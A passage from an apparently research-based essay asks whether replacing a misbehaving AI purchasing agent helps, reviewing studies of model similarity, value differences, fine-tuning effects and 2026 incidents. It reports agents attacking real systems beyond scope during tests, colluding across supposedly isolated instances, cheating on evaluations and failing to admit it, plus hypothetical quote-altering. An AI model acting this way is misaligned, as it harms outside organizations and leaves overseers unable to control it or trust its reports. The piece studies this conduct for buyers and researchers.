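Even with this adjustment, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One possible reason is that better models fail mainly on hard questions, much as good programmers failed on the same geometry. That would be bad for the manufacturer, because a replacement agent would fail on the same orders. Another possible reason is that some of the answer keys are wrong, so good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. In that case, the models would share fewer mistakes than they appear to.

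Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Managers who let their current agent test its possible replacements may therefore end up with a similar one, even if the agent is not trying to influence the choice.

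### Similar answers to open questions

Many purchasing decisions have no single right answer, because several suppliers would do. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests that also had no single right answer, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

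Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They examined pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues took to be the original study's threshold for convergence.

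They concluded that a real effect remains, because 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8. But both halves of each pair came from the same model, so the scores are evidence that a model repeats itself. The average scores between different models start at 0.71, about what different ideas score, so they are weaker evidence of similarity between developers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 23 open-weight models to 390 requests in 13 languages with answers that volunteers had written for a public dataset.

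| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Switching to a different model therefore adds more variety than restarting the same one, and closes slightly over half the gap between a single model's answers and people's. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain the result for a single model, but they did not repeat that check across different models. The exception was Basque, in which people's answers were more alike than the models'.

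Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. The census began in July 2026 with 44 models and had grown to 105 by October. Parikh gave the models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", normally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "Toyota" made up 94% for car brands. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

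These answers resemble the purchasing agent's favouritism more closely than exam mistakes do, although none of them is an error. In each case, models from more than twenty developers give the same name when many others would do. A model that names Toyota when asked for a car brand might still compare prices before buying a van. But if it chose a favourite whenever two quotes were close, a rival developer's model might well choose the same one.

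Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were. Models from American and Chinese developers had almost the same average score, so switching from one country's models to the other's would add little variety. The most unusual answers came from models with little training as assistants and from models that hobbyists had tuned to play characters. Some of those answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

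Instructions may change such defaults more easily than dismissing the agent would. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling images or told models to avoid the obvious choice, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The managers could tell their agent to consider suppliers it had not used before.

### Whether the models are converging

Studies disagree about whether newer models are more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to compare models released over three years and found that their answers had become less diverse.

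Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers in 25 ways, including meaning, wording, length and layout. In 15 open-weight models from five families, the embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but the distance rose by 9.6% when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. The sentence measure also correlated better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings). On most measures, individual models had become more repetitive but differed more from each other.

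Some of those differences would not matter to a buyer. The largest increases were in how models open and close their answers and how varied their vocabulary is, and a different closing phrase would not help the manufacturer. Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 current models on a scale where 1 means that another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 means that it is no closer than a random answer. Overall meaning scored 0.91, sentence-by-sentence meaning 0.81, and closing phrases 0.10. They used mostly small models to limit the cost of collecting thousands of answers, so the results may differ for the largest commercial models.

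Parikh found no general trend after accounting for the models' size and price class. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, but the latest generation of Claude gave less conventional ones. The evidence that current models say similar things is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more similar.

### Similar errors and the value of dismissal

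Kim and colleagues' 60% is a rate of agreement on errors, so it should not be used as a correlation of 0.6 in the threshold calculation. Suppose two purchasing agents always choose the same overpriced supplier when both go wrong, so their agreement on errors is 100%. If one overpays by $200 on 200 orders a year and the other does so on 50, they lose $40,000 and $10,000. Replacing the worse agent with the better one would save the managers $25,000 in the first year, after the $5,000 cost of switching. If each agent instead overpaid on 200 orders, but never on the same ones, the managers would gain nothing by switching, even though the agents had no errors in common.

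The threshold depends on how well one model's total losses predict another's. To estimate this, researchers would have to measure many kinds of costly fault in models from many developers and check whether the faults that are unusually bad in one model are also unusually bad in the others. Even the correlation of 0.65 for résumés shows only that two models tend to misjudge the same applicants in the same direction. It would be just as high if one model's errors were twice as large as the other's.

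Shared errors do not imply shared motives either, as in the earlier example of models that misread the same catalogues. Conversely, two agents could give quite different wrong answers in an exam and still both conceal a bad order from their managers.

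## Whether models from different developers share values and misconduct

Two purchasing agents might overpay on different orders but both alter suppliers' quotes to hide it. Managers who catch one agent doing this will want to know whether other models ever do the same, and how often. If they all do, but the current agent alters 20 quotes in every 1,000 orders and a rival would alter only five, switching would prevent three quarters of the alterations.

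Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much harm an altered quote does. If the manufacturer places 1,000 orders a year and loses $1,000 on each altered quote, switching costs $5,000 once and saves $15,000 a year. If a single altered quote could ruin the firm, switching hardly helps, because the better agent would still be more than 99% likely to alter at least one during the year.

A fault that every model has raises *m*, the average loss in the earlier threshold formula, but does not necessarily raise the correlation *r*. Dismissing an agent can therefore make such a fault less frequent, if the rates at which models show it differ enough, but cannot eliminate it.

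### Different priorities where the rules are unclear

Developers write rules for how their models should behave, but the rules sometimes conflict or leave a case open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by taking random pairs of legitimate values from a list of more than 3,000 and having language models write requests that set the two against each other. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

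Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, the answers diverged widely across most of the twelve.

The models' priorities mostly differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok more often expressed emotional depth. A manufacturer that wanted its agent to raise concerns about a supplier's labour practices might therefore do better with one developer's models than another's. But "business effectiveness", which is closer to a purchasing agent's usual work,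 did not differ clearly by developer, and some models expressed such values 4.5 times as often as another. A manufacturer that cared about business effectiveness would have to compare individual models.

These figures probably exaggerate how much models differ in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement, rewrote many of them so that the user already leaned to one side, and counted the models' priorities only in scenarios where the answers diverged most. Most of these scenarios concern matters that the developers' rules don't cover or don't cover clearly. Two models could weigh efficiency against ethics differently in those scenarios and still behave alike where the rules are clear, as they presumably are about altering a quote.

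Models from the same developer also disagreed with each other. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues had 26,295 scenarios on which OpenAI's five models strongly disagreed, although OpenAI had trained all five to follow the same published rules. The five Claude models disagreed on another 20,790. Managers may therefore be able to get an agent with different priorities without changing developers.

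Differences in values between models seem fairly stable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models choices between two defensible actions and placed the models on two scales of cultural values that social scientists use to compare countries. Changing the topic or the role a model played could move its scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. The order also changed little when eleven of the models answered in Russian.

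A buyer may not be able to predict much about a model's conduct from its values. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' expressed values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behavior in a donation task. Researchers have to observe models from different developers at work to find out whether they misbehave in the same ways.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer made unauthorized attacks on outside organizations' systems during tests. The largest case involved agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises in July. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

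About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from July 8 to July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercise was scored, so they could pass anyway. Their written reasoning indicates that they recognized that the attack was out of scope.

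Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. They resemble the twins Anna and Betty, since a threat to end one agent might have little effect if the others could use what it had learned. But some of these agents believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they may have thought they were giving up nothing. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records.

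On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. In August it found a fourth, from January. The four cases involved four Claude models and seven test runs. One outside contractor had built all the exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

At first, Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of a simulation. In a later, fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish their tasks. It still thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

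The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between July 25 and 28 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a hacking exercise (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

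OpenAI also disclosed a case found by Irregular, one of its outside testers, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then METR had collected 44 cases of misconduct by leading developers' agents, such as escaping from a test or inventing results, according to the technology news site The Decoder. These counts are evidence that the problem extends beyond one company, but they don't show how often each company's models misbehave, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

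### Faulty tests or faulty models

The models may have behaved alike because their situations were alike. All these agents were working on hacking exercises, several had tasks with no permitted solution, and the same contractor built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's and AISI's tests also ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Four intrusions in similarly faulty exercises are weaker evidence of a shared disposition than four in unrelated settings would be.

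AISI says its own test setup contributed to the misconduct in several ways. It had deliberately left internet access open and had not told the agents to avoid using it against real people. OpenAI also mentions the lack of explicit instructions about internet access in its account of the same tests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But AISI points out that these problems cannot fully explain the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

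Comparing models in the same test is one way to separate the two explanations. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. If the test alone caused these actions, the rates should be closer together. But the runs were not fully independent. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to others.

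The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. Even if they misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no such actions in that many runs would be about 28%. A manufacturer would face the same difficulty when testing a new purchasing agent. If the agent altered five quotes in every 1,000 orders, a trial of 200 orders would have a 37% chance of finding none.

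Anthropic also compared models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about 30%. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to the real world because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

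Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed something stronger, such as tighter limits on its access.

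So both the situation and the model matter. The manufacturer's managers might create a similar situation by telling their agent to buy parts at prices that no supplier will accept. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders a year have such targets, and the agent alters the quote in 80% of them, or 40 orders. A model that altered 30% would reduce that to 15, but the managers could reduce it to 20 with the old model by correcting half the targets. Correcting all of them would eliminate this particular problem whichever model they used.

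Managers cannot foresee every impossible task, though. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who said that better security controls alone would not prevent attacks like the hacking incidents as agents become more capable. If so, it is still worth looking for a model that misbehaves less often in a bad situation.

### How often models cheat

Shortly before its own incident, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compares cheating in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating here means taking a shortcut to the goal that goes beyond the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated computer system, and nobody prompted them to cheat. Another language model then read the record of each run and looked for attempts to cheat. The rates are minimum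 figures because that model may have missed some.

All five models in the comparison attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Switching from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview would have cut the rate by 45%. If the manufacturer was losing $40,000 a year to such attempts, and its losses fell in proportion, it would still lose about $22,000 a year. Switching to GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, would have cut the rate by only 19%. Both Anthropic models did better than all three OpenAI models, but with only five models, one company's models would all beat the other's by chance one time in five.

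Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI took this as a sign that the rate depends a good deal on how a developer trains its models. If so, developers can reduce cheating, and customers have a reason to reward those that do. Models also cheated in widely different ways, so checks a firm built to catch its old agent's cheating may miss the new agent's.

Customers would have trouble measuring for themselves how often each model cheats. When AISI asked the models about suspicious actions, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Managers who relied on their agents' own accounts could therefore choose an agent because it admits to less cheating, even if another agent cheats less. Dismissal is also a weaker deterrent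 when cheating is hard to detect.

### Tests that rank the same models in opposite orders

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had built a new test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards of the released product. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what it was authorized to target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. On this evidence, any customer worried about misconduct should have upgraded to Astra.

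Later that month, AISI reported the opposite order for another kind of misconduct. In simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unsanctioned attacks through software that other organizations rely on. A customer worried mainly about such attacks would have done better to stay with an older model.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket had already objected that OpenAI's launch announcement for the new model left out independent findings of such simulated attacks, although OpenAI described them in a longer document published with the model.

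The two results are compatible because the tests gave the models different tasks and counted different things, but they make choosing a replacement harder. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept their ranking on cultural values when the circumstances changed, whereas Astra and Sol swapped places between the two misconduct tests. Managers who choose a replacement by its score on a published test may get a model that is better on that test but worse at their own work.

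The best choice of developer also varies from test to test. The following table shows how much a principal could have reduced misconduct in four of the tests by switching models.

| Test | From | To | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cheating | GPT-5.4 (14.1%) | Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%) | 45% |
| AISI, exercise of July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (21%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) | 86% |
| Anthropic, simulated incident | Claude Mythos 5 (about 80%) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (about 30%) | about 60% |
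| OpenAI, limits of authorization | GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) | GPT-6 Astra (0%) | 100% |

The cheating results favour Anthropic, and the July exercise results favour OpenAI. In the other two tests, a principal could have greatly reduced misconduct by switching to another model from the same developer, probably at a lower switching cost. The table leaves out the five models that took no unsanctioned actions in the July exercise, because they had too few runs to tell whether they were better than GPT-5.6 Sol. All the rates come from hacking exercises or deliberately difficult tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a purchasing agent would misbehave on routine orders. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized transactions and other harmful actions in realistic workplace tests. Those tests are closer to a purchasing agent's work, but OpenAI, which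 sells the model, ran them.

Changing to a developer's newer model is easy, but it can make misconduct more or less likely. Anthropic found that the tendency to dismiss inconvenient evidence had generally declined over successive Claude models, except in Mythos 5, and that additional training aimed at good conduct reduced it further. A customer who moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would probably have benefited. The customer who moved from Sol to Astra may have gained or lost, depending on which kind of misconduct is more likely in its work.

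## Whether fine-tuning a shared base model changes its dispositions

A customer who switches from one commercial model to another gets whatever dispositions the developer has given the new one. The manufacturer's managers could instead fine-tune an open-weight model on past orders that they have corrected. The resulting agent might choose suppliers differently, or it might fill in the firm's order forms perfectly and still favour the same three suppliers. If twenty manufacturers fine-tuned the same model and changed only such superficial behaviour, they would find it no easier to replace their agents than if they had all used the model unaltered.

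### Where the sameness begins

Developers fine-tune base models in stages, first on sample requests paired with good answers and later with rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the stage at which a model's answers become alike. They tested versions of two open-weight model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, saved after each stage. They gave every version the 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' study, repeating each request 50 times.

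After the first stage, the average similarity between two answers from the same model was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even different ideas often score about 0.7 on this kind of measure, so the scores make the answers look more alike than they are. But the comparison between stages doesn't depend on the exact level.

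Fortier and colleagues then tested base models, which continue a text rather than answer requests. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence about time and let it supply the metaphor. With a plain opening, the metaphors were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The researchers repeated the test with two other base models and four other subjects. The table gives each model's most common metaphor and how often it appeared.

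| Subject | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

These models had favourites before anyone trained them as assistants. A firm that starts from a different base model may get a different favourite, as happened with time, or the same one, as happened with doubt and language.

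### What it takes to override a default

To test how far training examples could change these favourites, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors about other subjects that taught it only the form of the answer. The model then had a clear favourite for four of the five subjects, although none of those favourites appeared in its training examples.

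Next they added a single metaphor for each subject to the training data. Its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92% if it was already the model's most common metaphor, and reached between 1% and 12% if it had been the sixth most common. The model did not adopt implausible metaphors about food from a single example. After training on one example that compared time to a sandwich, it still wrote about a river 48% of the time. It adopted the food metaphor for time only when the training data contained five to seven copies of it.

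Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen a model's existing habits but not introduce new ones. Their test with repeated examples suggests otherwise, since seven copies are less than 1% of the training examples. A fine-tuned model keeps the base model's habits by default, but targeted training can override them. If the manufacturer's corrected orders for bearings consistently go to the cheapest supplier, the agent may well learn to order from that supplier. For parts that the examples leave out, it will probably keep the base model's preferences.

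Metaphors are a weak proxy for dispositions, though. A model's choice of noun has no consequences for anyone and doesn't indicate whether the model would conceal a bad order. Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned only one small model, on far fewer examples than commercial developers use. Hao and Ho came closer to studying dispositions by changing what models said about being replaced, but they too measured words rather than conduct.

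A correction may also affect only the kind of task the owner used to teach it. One experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box. On other kinds of questions, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer also included a sentence saying "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate on other questions rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain. The managers might therefore make their corrected orders more effective by including the rule behind each correction, but they would still have to test the agent on purchases unlike the examples.

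### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A firm can also change its model without knowing it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to it, which they called "subliminal learning". *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model, which has the same base model but no such instruction, trains on the numbers and afterwards names owls as its favourite animal. The preference did not pass on when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student with different base models.

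*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers produces a similar shift in the student, which then affects its answers about animals. Reversing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, so training on one model's numbers need not shift a different model in the same direction.

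Dubiński and colleagues found that misconduct can be passed on in the same way. They altered a Qwen model so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess program, then had it write number sequences. Three students trained on 100,000 of these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games on average, compared with 10.9% for the untouched model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the cheating.

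In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a female name. After training only on the teacher's numbers, students answered 23.5% of requests with such names in French, and none of the others. A purchasing agent with a hidden rule like this could pass any trial that did not trigger it.

Later work suggests that a common base model makes such transfer much stronger but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained student models on numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared these students with controls whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows how many students gave the favourite animal a higher probability than any control, and the median rise among those students.

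| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In another method, the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. Preferences then passed between different models, and sharing a base model no longer gave a consistent advantage. Developers who distilled one another's models this way could make them more alike even if their base models differed. But a firm that can see only a commercial model's finished text cannot use this method. Tang and colleagues also did most of their detailed tests on models far smaller than commercial ones.

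An owner who checks only for the teacher's own trait may also miss what the student has learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourite colours, animals and cities. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait strengthened more in the student than the teacher's trait did. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

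Suppose the managers delete every order that the old purchasing agent placed with its three favourite suppliers, then train a new agent on the rest. If both agents come from the same base model, the remaining orders might still pass on some of the favouritism. This would raise *k*, the share of the old agent's aims that its successor serves, even if the old agent had not tried to influence its successor. The new agent might instead favour similar suppliers that the managers had not thought to check. But none of these experiments involved purchasing, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

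### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also change a model's behavior far outside their subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some of them it expressed a willingness to kill people. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

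The effect was less common than the best-known figure suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure, about 20% of the model's answers being misaligned, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two, because any fine-tuning can make conduct slightly worse. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open-weight models, two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more in only one. The two that did so in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters. A firm that tested its training data on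 a small, cheap model might therefore miss a problem that appears when it trains a large model on the same data.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned to write the flawed code. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of that skill. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

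They conclude that owners can prevent emergent misalignment, but all 12 models that they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. Stopping the training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. This is partly because reckless medical advice is itself close to the harmful conduct that the test measures.

Other work suggests that the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict from the subject of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor features of the data strongly influence this effect.

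In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The starting model therefore still matters, even when the fine-tuned model behaves nothing like it.

The old agent's uncorrected orders would resemble the insecure code, because both are bad work that the model presents as good. Besides the favouritism, the new agent might learn from them a wider habit of misleading the people it works for.

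### When later training rewards misconduct

An owner can also fine-tune a model by letting it try a task many times and rewarding good results, instead of training it to copy examples. The managers might reward their agent for low recorded prices, which it could achieve by finding cheaper suppliers or by altering the quotes. They might hope that the developer had already given the model a good enough character that it wouldn't alter the quotes.

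In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well such a character holds up. They trained an open-weight OpenAI model to follow a short set of principles, including honesty and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it in further training for breaking them. The model learned both kinds of misconduct they rewarded. Its character training slowed one somewhat but prevented neither, even when the researchers kept rewarding good conduct alongside the bad.

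Some of the character survived in other situations. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models cheated about half as often on a different kind of task as the original model, which had received the same rewards for cheating. But their misconduct could be harder to deal with. They often reasoned that their principles did not cover the case at hand, and automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats on one set of programming tasks. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards for misconduct, so a real firm's mistakes might have weaker effects.

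Fine-tuning can also undo good conduct without rewarding misconduct. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned two versions of a larger Qwen model on harmless general requests. Other researchers had trained both versions to behave better in tests of harmful, self-interested actions. At the worst point, one version had lost 88% of that improvement. The other, which had first been trained on documents about its principles, had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. A manufacturer that corrected its agent's favouritism could similarly lose the correction when it later fine-tuned the agent to handle a new order form.

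### A firm that retrained another developer's model

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, R1 tended to avoid the question or give the official answer. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 of these subjects, then trained the model on roughly 40,000 prompts about them, paired with factual answers.

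Perplexity said it tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 prompts about sensitive subjects, with people and language models judging whether the answers were evasive. It also reported that the model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests. If these results are right, targeted fine-tuning changed a disposition that matters much more to users than a favourite metaphor. But tests of censorship and reasoning would not show whether the model's other conduct had changed, or whether it still had R1's other faults.

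### What an owner would have to measure

To learn whether fine-tuning has changed their agent, the managers would have to run it and the original model on the same orders. They would also need a control, a copy of the original fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, to separate the effect of their examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Training more than once would help too, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one run but not in the other.

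The test should include kinds of purchase missing from the training examples. Suppose the original model's favouritism costs $40,000 a year, spread evenly over all orders, and the kinds of purchase in the training examples make up half of those orders. Fine-tuning removes three quarters of the favouritism in that half and none in the rest. The true cost is now $25,000 a year, but managers who tested only those kinds of purchase would estimate it at $10,000.

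The managers would also have to test for other kinds of misconduct separately. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on code, only five of the 15 affected cases showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a test for one would often have missed the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behavior, each with a matched harmless control. It also measures ability, coherence and refusals, which helps to distinguish worse behavior from a loss of competence. They would have to repeat all these tests after every later round of fine-tuning.

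Managers need these measurements to judge whether the firm's own model would be a useful replacement for a vendor's agent. If the firm's model actually costs $25,000 a year and switching costs $5,000, dismissing a vendor's agent saves money in the first year only if that agent costs them more than $30,000. If they believed the $10,000 estimate for the firm's model, they would dismiss an agent that cost them $20,000, expecting to save $5,000, and would lose $10,000 instead.

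## How many independent suppliers of frontier models there are

A firm that would rather not fine-tune its own model has to buy from the developers of frontier models, the most capable models on the market at a given time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that came out within ten days, but these have fewer than eight separate origins. The number of separate origins matters to managers who want a replacement with different dispositions.

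### From products to base models

Buyers often get a model as part of a product, such as a purchasing tool that a software firm has built on it. Many products can run on one model, and several vendors can sell it. Customers can get Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each of these four vendors supplied five makers of purchasing tools, the manufacturer could collect twenty offers for tools that all run on the same model.

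Google released three of the eight November models, OpenAI and Anthropic two each, and Alibaba one. Anthropic's two, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Other models in the same family may also share a base model. If each of the four developers trained its own, there are between four and seven separate base models.

Models from two different developers may share an origin. Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation for the near-perfect agreement between a Google model and one from Writer.

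### Counting by capability

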